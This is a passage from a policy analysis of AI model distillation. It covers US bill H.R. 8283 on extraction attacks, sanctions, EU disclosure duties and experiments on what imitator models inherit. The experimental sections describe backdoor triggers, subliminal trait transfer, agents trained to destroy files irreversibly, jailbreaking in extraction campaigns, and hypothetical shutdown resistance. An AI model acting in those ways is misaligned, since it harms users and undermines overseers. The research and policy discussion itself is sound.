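The case for holding the original model's developer liable for an imitator's harms is weaker than the case for holding a brand-name drug company liable for a generic's. Anthropic can foresee that people will train models on Claude's answers, but nothing it writes has to be copied, unlike a brand-name drug's warning label. The imitator's maker can change or withhold its own model, so it would not have the protection from failure-to-warn lawsuits that *Mensing* gives generic makers, who cannot change their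 labels. The maker may also have collected the answers against Anthropic's wishes, whereas US drug law deliberately encourages generic copying.

Even the California rule would not produce a shutdown duty. It lets a patient injured by a generic drug seek damages from the original drug's maker for an inadequate warning, but it neither empowers nor requires that maker to withdraw the generic from sale. The closest equivalent for a teacher model's developer would be a duty to warn regulators of a dangerous flaw. The developer could do this without knowing everyone who had trained a model on the teacher's outputs.

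## The view that the law should act on the taking of outputs

Regulating imitators by capability or by descent means waiting until an imitator exists. Leading American developers and many members of Congress want the law to act earlier, when a company collects a model's answers without permission. At that stage the traffic still passes through the developer's servers, so the developer has some chance of detecting and blocking it. Once a company has saved the answers, neither the developer nor a regulator may learn of the new model until its release.

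### Why developers and Congress want to stop collection

In February 2026, the month of Anthropic's allegation, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to Defense One (2026). Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation.

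The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, gives three reasons for concern. Foreign competitors benefit from expensive American research without making a similar investment, the abilities they gain can support military and intelligence work, and a distilled model may lose the teacher's safeguards. The center also thinks existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak to deal with campaigns on this scale.

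FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, sees distillation as a loophole in American export controls on chips. The controls limit the computing power that Chinese companies can buy, but distillation lets those companies reach a given level of ability with less of it. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that stopping distillation would give the United States time to develop its models safely. This assumes that American developers would use the time to work on safety.

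Most of these arguments are about money and national power. Only the argument about safeguards concerns the kind of danger a shutdown duty is meant to address, and that danger does not depend on whether the developer permitted the use of its outputs. The argument about free-riding is weaker if the copies are poor. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by Asia Times, concedes that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". But a model can perform far worse than the original and still be useful to an army.

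### What H.R. 8283 forbids

The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. Its official title gives its purpose as preventing foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models". The bill's definition of the forbidden conduct is mainly about collecting a model's outputs, although the wording of the title better fits stealing its weights.

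As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps the weights private and controls access. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
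- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of service that specifically forbid using outputs to train or improve another model

The government would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model. It could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, their focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match between the queries and another model's development schedule. Anthropic's account of MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model is evidence of this kind. The definition also seems to cover a company that uses Claude only to grade its own model's answers, a use that New York's distillation clause apparently left out.

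The bill sets no minimum for compute, cost or number of queries, so collecting 4,000 answers could count as an attack. Training that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack, however many answers it uses. The sanctions apply to "entities of concern", meaning companies based in or controlled from countries such as China and Russia, and any other foreign company that carries out an attack.

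| Who obtains the material | Could the bill's sanctions apply? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory using false accounts | Yes |
| A French company training on answers against the owner's terms | Yes, because the attack itself makes it an entity of concern |
| An American company doing the same | No, because it is not a foreign entity |
| A Chinese laboratory whose contract allows the training | No |
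| A Chinese laboratory training on answers that other people have published | Doubtful, because it has not queried the model |
| A foreign thief who copies the weights | Doubtful, because the definition assumes querying |

### The sanctions and the bill's progress

The State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and would publish a list of their names. A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that American exporters need a licence to supply. The President could also block an attacker's property in the United States under emergency economic powers.

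The bill requires an Entity List vote only for attacks made after the government finishes its first assessment, so the campaigns that prompted the bill would not trigger a vote by themselves. The President could still block the property of the companies behind those campaigns, and the Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List without the bill.

The bill has no provision dealing with the finished model. It does not require anyone to withdraw, recall or delete an imitator, nor does it forbid Americans to use one. Blocking a company's property might stop an American firm from paying that company for a hosted model. But someone who had already downloaded the weights and had no dealings with the company could keep running them.

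The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The vote was 43 to 0, and The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, then listed votes in the full House and the Senate as pending. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed attaching the text to a larger bill and giving the State Department's tasks to the Commerce Department. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the Act.

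In October, members of both parties proposed a second bill, under which the federal standards agency NIST would help develop guidance on countering distillation. One sponsor said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation encourages stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance might make outputs harder to collect, but it would not affect models that companies had already trained.

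### What the US government has done

The White House issued its memorandum the day after the committee vote. It committed the government to sharing intelligence about distillation campaigns with American companies and exploring ways to hold those responsible accountable, according to The Next Web. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from IAPS, a think tank that supports government action, called for specific accountability measures and for policy linking distillation to chip exports.

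The government has been slow to use the Entity List against AI laboratories. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025 as security risks, but the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*.

The pressure increased in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List action would be on the agenda when Chinese companies distilled models covertly. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).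 Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an official described the discussions about adding Moonshot to the Entity List as preliminary.

Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. The Commerce Department listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in late November, but its reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

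Controls on computing power have gone further. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres by requiring licences. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule would slow a Chinese company just as much if it had never trained on another model's outputs, so it does not impose a duty based on a model's descent from another.

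The Business Times also reports that Z.AI, one of the six companies in the September advisory from American security agencies, missed a planned November release of its next flagship model. One anonymous source said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If the source is right, developers can delay an imitator without a new law by guarding their own services.

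### China's response

China's government disputes both the distillation accusations and the principle behind them. In July, the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) said the accusations lacked evidence and legal support and amounted to a double standard. It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. In September it promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US government used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered talks, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI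 firms* (2026).

The argument about timing is not very strong, because a company can add a teacher's answers in the last stages of training. If Anthropic's logs are accurate, MiniMax switched to a new teacher within a day. There is also public evidence that Chinese organisations train on American models' outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters found a range of methods for doing so in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters' review does not settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable.

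The complaint about a double standard is partly right. H.R. 8283 protects only models owned by Americans, so a Chinese developer would have no remedy under the bill if an American company used false accounts to collect answers from its closed model. But an American company that trains on an open-weight Chinese model under a licence that allows it has done nothing comparable to opening false accounts.

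### What the teacher's developer owes

H.R. 8283 treats the teacher model's developer only as a victim. The developer may share information with the Commerce Department but does not have to, and it has no duty to make its model's outputs harder to collect.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to creating such a duty. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. Someone who collects a model's answers to train another model is using the first model. If training on those answers could enable the new model to help people make biological weapons, the original model's provider arguably has to consider that risk. The provider could object that the risk comes from someone else's model, which it cannot test or control. Article 55 does not mention imitation, so the Act does not settle the matter.

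The voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with Article 55, does not settle the question either. Its safety and security chapter lists features that can make a model riskier, including vulnerability to exfiltration and to the removal of safeguards, but not the possibility that outsiders will train on the model's answers. The chapter's security commitment covers unauthorised access, unauthorised release and model theft, while the detailed measures mostly protect the weights. Opening a false account might count as unauthorised access. But its user receives the same kind of answers as any paying customer, so a provider could reasonably read the commitment as covering only break-ins.

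The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A strong open-weight imitator could therefore exempt the developers of weaker closed models from their commitment to protect their weights.

The Commission's guidelines have a similar gap, since their list of serious incidents omits the collection of a model's answers. In June, a proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) listed both systematic querying and the copying of weights as things AI might be vulnerable to. The Commission could close its gap by adding large-scale collection to its list of incidents, and it would then at least learn which models to watch for imitators.

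Since developers have so far failed to stop the collection of outputs, a duty to prevent all of it would be unfair. A duty to take reasonable steps would be more workable. Developers can check who is behind an account, look for coordinated traffic, limit access to a model's reasoning and warn each other about suspicious customers. Anthropic introduced safeguards of this general kind in October, according to Zhou. These measures can inconvenience honest customers, including researchers who send a model thousands of odd questions to test its safety.

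If the aim is to prevent dangerous imitators, the content of the teacher's answers matters more than their number. A model that refuses to help design a pathogen gives a collector no such help to train on. The White House memorandum says that the campaigns also use jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get round such refusals. A developer that makes its model harder to jailbreak therefore protects the public both from its own customers and from users of any imitator.

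### The charge of regulatory capture

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher known for his work on open models, calls the campaign against distillation regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to serve their own interests. The developers would benefit from the campaign. The tighter export controls that Anthropic requested in July, for example, would have held back its competitors whether or not they had distilled Claude.

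H.R. 8283 gives the charge some support because it relies on terms of service. A developer can forbid customers in its terms to train other models on its outputs, and a foreign competitor that broke those terms could then face federal sanctions, even if it had used its real name and paid for every answer.

The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026) reports that experts have raised a similar objection, because terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. They propose a definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists, so that it does not rely only on what the accusing developer has disclosed, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's aim but also wants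 changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

Supporters can reply that the developers' commercial interest does not make their accusations false. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA said that six Chinese companies had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in campaigns going back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. But some of their evidence must have come from the developers, whose servers recorded the traffic, so their warning is not entirely independent support.

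Other critics say that distillation is ordinary practice. The agencies agree, and H.R. 8283 calls authorised training on a model's outputs a legitimate research method. That addresses fears of a general ban on distillation, but not Lambert's complaint, because the developer would still decide which training was authorised.

Critics also point out that the developers trained their own models on other people's work, often without asking. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". In 2025, a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. A court that reasoned the same way about Claude's answers might allow training on them but penalise the use of false accounts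 to collect them.

That reasoning supports a narrow law against fraud much more than a law that enforces whatever terms a developer writes. Congress could therefore answer much of the charge of regulatory capture by removing the third item from H.R. 8283's definition and requiring published evidence. An American company that opened false accounts should then face penalties too.

### Imitators already released

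Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop people who have downloaded K3 from running it, but the model's size gives governments some leverage over its use. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited by China Money Network think most companies would struggle to run it themselves. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 in return for up to 30% of the revenue. A government could deal with three cloud companies much more easily than with everyone who has a copy. But H.R. 8283 would not require those companies to refuse to host K3, and a much smaller imitator would not need their servers. For example, the fine-tuned model in the earlier EU example has 32 billion parameters and could run on a single server.

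Other American measures try to reduce demand for Chinese models. Zhou mentions bans on government purchases. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill, advanced in Congress in September, that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Publicity may persuade a bank to choose another model, but it won't deter someone who wants to use K3 for a cyberattack.

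If tests found that K3 could help people make a pathogen, a regulator would still need a law about dangerous models to order K3's withdrawal, and would have to direct the orders to Moonshot and the companies hosting it.

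## Evidence on what an imitator takes over from its teacher

The case for extending an order from a teacher to its imitators assumes that they share whatever made the teacher dangerous. That could be an ability, such as writing working attack code, a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way), or a lack of safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Experiments suggest that abilities pass through outputs fairly well, that hidden dispositions mostly don't when the two models have separate origins, and that training on outputs often weakens safeguards. In some of these experiments, the model being trained, called the student, starts from the same weights as the teacher, which is rarely true of an outsider's imitator.

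### What outputs add to a model's abilities

Early evidence suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but they still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. People hired to compare the answers had trouble telling the imitations from the original. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a strong base model was a commercial advantage, but that two groups with equally strong base models could easily copy each other's behaviour. It is easier for an imitator to start with a comparable base model today, because open-weight models are far better than they were in 2023.

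Later experiments found larger gains, especially when the teacher's outputs included its reasoning steps. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on solutions written by three commercial models. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and MATH is a set of harder competition problems.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
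| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The gain on GSM8K probably overstates what the student learned from its teachers. A model that scores below 1% on school problems may be failing to set out its answers in the expected form. If so, training on the teachers' solutions partly brought out an ability the student already had. On MATH, training on the teachers' working raised the student's score by only one to five points over training on answers alone. The student learned less from summaries of the working than from the full version, but the summaries still helped, so hiding a model's full reasoning makes imitation harder but does not prevent it.

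The gains on long practical tasks are smaller. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a student model can ask a stronger model for advice during training, sees only the text of its replies, and later works alone. A student with 4 billion weights gained 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 5.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. A student with 9 billion weights gained 9.9 and 4.4 points. On the method's own test tasks, students succeeded 47.5% of the time without either kind of training on the advice, 55.4% when they only imitated the adviser's responses, and 59.8% with the full method. Imitation alone therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement.

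A student model can learn almost all of a narrow ability from its teachers. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in predicting which sentences readers pay attention to. Five commercial models scored 10,000 documents, and a student with 8 billion weights trained on their combined scores, without any text written by the teachers. The student kept 90% of the five models' joint advantage over a simple baseline and matched the best individual model.

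*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation improved student models in most set-ups, but on some tasks at least one student did worse than before training. None of these experiments measured a dangerous ability such as designing a pathogen. They suggest that an imitator learns best what its teacher's answers repeatedly demonstrate, so what it learns depends heavily on the questions its maker asked the teacher.

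### How much the accused laboratories gained

Anthropic made a much broader claim in February 2026, writing that the three Chinese laboratories' apparently rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It published no comparison of models trained with and without Claude's answers.

An essay on the site beren.io, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), argues that the effect of distillation has been oversold. According to the essay, frontier models' outputs are an efficient way to start a model on reasoning, particularly when added fairly early in training, but Chinese laboratories probably wouldn't slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects a temporary setback for laboratories that rely on the practice. It suggests that independent laboratories would suffer more than large technology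 companies such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call distillation's influence plausibly significant. They also list other ways Chinese laboratories benefit from the United States, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning staff. With so many possible causes, an improvement that follows a distillation campaign is weak evidence that the campaign produced it. Nathan Lambert adds another complication. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a laboratory can distil without using Claude or GPT at all.

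Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell from test results whether a model imitates a teacher. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, K3 scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but far below them in mathematics and in a British government institute's test of cyberattack skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the cyber result as support for the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. An imitator would plausibly have this profile, since it would be strong on the tasks its maker had collected answers for and weaker elsewhere. But a company could produce the same profile without a teacher by concentrating on popular benchmarks.

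### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A student can also take up a disposition that nobody could find by reading its training data. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated their procedure:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
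3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. It never receives the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The effect can be very large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 such answers. A student that learned through the smallest possible low-rank adapter, a small set of added numbers, named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that updated all its weights.

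*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues explained subliminal learning by the starting weights that teacher and student share. In a simplified version of their argument, training has moved the teacher's weights from θ to θ + d, where d is small, while the student is still at θ. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by approximately Jd, where the matrix J records how the outputs change with the weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJd. The inner product of that direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. This holds whatever the prompts are about, so the student may also acquire the teacher's other traits. The argument doesn't apply if the two models began with different weights, because d is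 then no longer small.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. In one of their tests, a student with a transferred liking for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with its standard opening instruction but only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. They also found that the effect disappeared when training updated all of a student's weights. Feng and colleagues later showed that students trained this way do acquire the trait if they see enough distinct examples, though they need orders of magnitude more than students trained with a small adapter. A company with millions of saved answers could have enough for the trait to transfer, provided its model and the teacher had the same starting weights.

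### Students with a different starting model

Most imitators do not share their teacher's starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying one property at a time in small models, most of which had 160 million weights. They counted a transfer only if the student preferred the animal more strongly than did every comparison student, whose teachers had no such preference.

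| What teacher and student share | Runs with a transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared starting point. But the table shows that little passes without one, especially as its medians cover only the successful runs. With larger models, even that small effect may vanish. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated model families. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that loved cats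 named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% for an untrained Qwen model.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In an experiment that Feng and colleagues describe, a teacher model with a strong liking for, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and filters removed every answer that referred to the country. Student models from other families still acquired the liking. Later studies found faint traces of it in the filtered text, which people and other models could often identify by reading. This looks more like normal imitation of weak evidence than a hidden signal, and it is probably more relevant to a company that trains on a chatbot's answers.

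In case (a), where a developer distils its own model, hidden traits are therefore a serious concern, especially if the small model starts from the large one's weights. In case (b), the outsider's open-weight base model and the closed teacher usually have separate origins, so little should pass between them. The exception is when the teacher's developer built it from the same open-weight model. An outsider who trains a fresh copy of that model on the teacher's answers then recreates the conditions of the original experiment. In case (c), the new model starts from random weights, so it shares no origin with any teacher.

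Applying these conclusions to frontier models is an extrapolation. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used only open models that shared a starting point with their teachers, and left closed frontier models to future work.

### Harmful habits

Some researchers have tested traits that, unlike a preference for cats, might justify a shutdown order. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing directories. A filter discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "remove", or named a destructive tool.

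Student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. Some of that rise came from the plans' short, abrupt style, because the rate also rose, to 6.9%, for a student whose teacher preferred reversible actions. In a simulated environment that executed the students' actions, 33.9% of runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the student of the milder teacher and 6.4% for the model without this training. Results varied widely between repetitions, with the rate of destructive first actions ranging from 8.8% to 59.8%. The students mostly obeyed when a task expressly forbade destruction.

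Those students shared the teacher's starting model. When Dang and colleagues used a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but in one of three repetitions they fell well below the starting rate. The study had no equivalent Qwen student trained on a milder teacher, so the style of the plans might account for part of the rise. This is some evidence, though not strong, that a harmful habit can pass from one model family to another.

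Students can also pick up broader misbehaviour from harmless material. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses and then used them to supervise students on benign prompts. Each student started as a copy of its teacher from before that fine-tuning. The students picked up some of the misbehaviour whether they trained on the teacher's text or on its token probabilities, though less from text, which is usually all an outsider gets. Supervision by an aligned teacher, one that behaved safely and helpfully, restored good behaviour in misaligned students, so students can acquire desirable traits in the same way.

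A model can pick up habits visible in its teacher's outputs without sharing the teacher's weights. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a separate coding model trained on records of Claude's work, and finds that the student used every type of action Claude did. If a regulator withdrew a teacher because it routinely disabled security checks while fixing software, there would be good reason to check whether a model trained on that work does the same.

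Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is much less likely to reach an imitator. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger, which they did at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1% of triggered requests, almost the same as before training. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for ordinary instructions refused 57.5% of triggered requests on average, and one refused 85.5%, though none had seen an example containing the trigger. A trigger planted in a large model could therefore still work in a small version that the developer trains on probabilities, but not in a rival's imitator trained on text.

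In the same experiments, knowledge of a science test did pass through text. When a teacher had been trained on the test's questions, students that learned from its answers to unrelated requests improved by an average of 4.8 points. Mansurov and colleagues think such training broadly affects a model's outputs, whereas a trigger barely affects them until somebody uses it.

None of these experiments measured resistance to shutdown. If a teacher resisted only when someone tried to turn it off, its answers to programming questions would rarely show the behaviour, and the trigger results suggest that an imitator trained on them would not learn it. But if the resistance came from a general disposition to pursue tasks whatever the consequences, those answers might show it in many small ways. A regulator that withdrew a model for resisting shutdown would have reason to test its imitators for the same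 fault, but little basis for presuming that they had it.

### Whether safeguards survive

Anthropic also claims that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. This is true of safeguards outside the model, such as separate programs that screen prompts and answers, or staff who close suspicious accounts. Training on the model's text cannot copy these. An imitator's developer has to build its own, and it cannot rely on them once it publishes the weights.

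A developer trains refusals into its model, so an imitator could learn them from examples. But a company that collects answers about programming sees few refusals, and training on those answers may weaken the refusals its base model had already learned. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that student models from several families became more willing to comply with harmful requests after distillation on harmless tasks.

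*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) tests something close to case (b). The imitator was an open-weight Llama model fine-tuned on answers from Meditron, a medical model. On 50 prompts designed to draw out harmful medical advice, the imitator gave unsafe answers to 43, Meditron to 33 and the original Llama model to 23. This is a limited test of Anthropic's claim, because Meditron itself answered most of the prompts unsafely and so had few safeguards to pass on.

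Deliberate attempts to transfer safety have had mixed results. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training students on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to help them resist jailbreaks made them easier to jailbreak. Attacks on o1-mini itself succeeded only 3.1% of the time. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students taught a teacher's reasoning about safety remained less safe than the teacher. In *DART* (2026), a student learned to reason about its task but did not learn the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

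*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distillation preserved some protections better than other ways of training a model to reason. In one privacy attack, distilled models leaked information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for ordinary instruction-trained models. But they also refused 32% of harmless prompts in an ethics test, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models.

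Overall, the evidence supports Anthropic's claim as a warning about what happens if the imitator's maker takes no safety measures of its own, whether or not the distillation was illicit. None of these experiments tested models from the accused laboratories, which can do their own safety training.

A teacher's refusals may also protect the public less than they seem to, because its ordinary answers can teach general skills that some dangerous abilities depend on. Even if Claude never wrote an attack for someone collecting its outputs, its answers to millions of ordinary programming questions could help an imitator become a capable hacker. Hacking may be unusual in this respect, since the skills it requires overlap so heavily with those used in legitimate work.

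### Which grounds for an order carry over

How far an order against the teacher gives a regulator reason to act against other models depends on why it issued the order.

| Ground for the order | Developer's own distilled model | Outsider's imitator |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability that the teacher's answers demonstrate | Likely to share at least some of it | Likely to share some of it if its maker collected such answers |
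| A dangerous ability that the teacher refuses to use | Possible | Possible if ordinary answers teach the underlying skills |
| A harmful habit visible in ordinary answers | Likely | Likely |
| A hidden disposition | Likely if the models share starting weights | Weak or absent unless they share starting weights |
| Behaviour behind a secret trigger | Plausible if it trained on probabilities | Unlikely |
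| Weak refusals | Needs its own test | Needs its own test, and may be worse than the teacher |
| The developer's poor security or missing documents | Applies, since the company is the same | Does not apply |

In the table, "likely" means likely enough to justify an early test but not an automatic shutdown, because the experiments do not show what share of imitators inherit a particular danger.

The first row depends on what the imitator's maker asked for. According to Anthropic, the February campaigns mainly asked for coding, reasoning and work with software tools. If the Commission withdrew Claude because it could break into company networks without help, models trained on those answers would be among the first to test. If it withdrew Claude for giving detailed help with growing a virus, 13 million exchanges about programming would be little evidence of whether MiniMax's model could give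 the same help.

An imitator may need to be shut down even when its teacher does not. Suppose a teacher has the knowledge to help with a biological weapon but reliably refuses, and its developer screens every request. A regulator would have no reason to withdraw it. An imitator could acquire much of that knowledge without the refusals or the screening, and would then need to be shut down. A rule that extended orders from teachers to imitators would not cover it, because there would be no order against the teacher to extend.

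## Evidence on whether descent can be proved and an order carried out

Before a regulator could test the models trained on a withdrawn model's outputs, it would have to identify them. Their developers usually know whose outputs they used, and EU law already requires them to publish some of this information.

### What a maker must say about its teachers

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the section on synthetic data covers data that the provider created, or had someone create, to train its model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The Commission explicitly mentions distillation and AI feedback used in reinforcement learning. A company that used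 Claude only to grade its own model's answers would therefore apparently have to report that use.

The provider must:

- state whether it used such data, and whether the data were text, images, audio or video
- name each general-purpose model on the market that generated the data, and link to that model's own summary if there is one
- give information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones

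The European Commission says that knowing whether a model was distilled from another may help companies understand how others have used their models. The Commission's concern here is fair competition, not safety, but a regulator looking for imitators could use the same information.

The summary need not include the number of the teacher's answers used, their share of the data, the prompts, or whether the teacher's developer allowed the training. The provider reports the total amount of text only by ticking one of three ranges, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens. A provider that trained on 4,000 of Claude's answers and one that trained on 16 million could therefore file identical summaries. Whether the teacher's name appears depends on how the provider got the answers.

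| How the maker got the teacher's answers | What it must disclose |
|---|---|
| Collected them itself | The teacher's name, if the teacher is on the market |
| Paid a contractor to generate them | The same |
| Obtained an existing private dataset | The dataset's name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Downloaded a public dataset | The dataset's name if it exceeds 3% of the public data of that type, otherwise a general description |
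| Crawled them from websites | The main domains, but not the teacher |
| Used the teacher only to clean or label other data | Nothing in the synthetic-data section |

A developer that wanted to hide its teacher model could buy an existing dataset of outputs instead of commissioning one. Without seeing the contract, the Commission would have trouble telling whether a dataset had been commissioned.

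### What makers have disclosed

Providers were slow to publish these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM3 model omitted the field for models on the market used to generate training data and put that information in the next field. Blankvoort and colleagues thought this was easy to fix and otherwise rated the summary fairly well.

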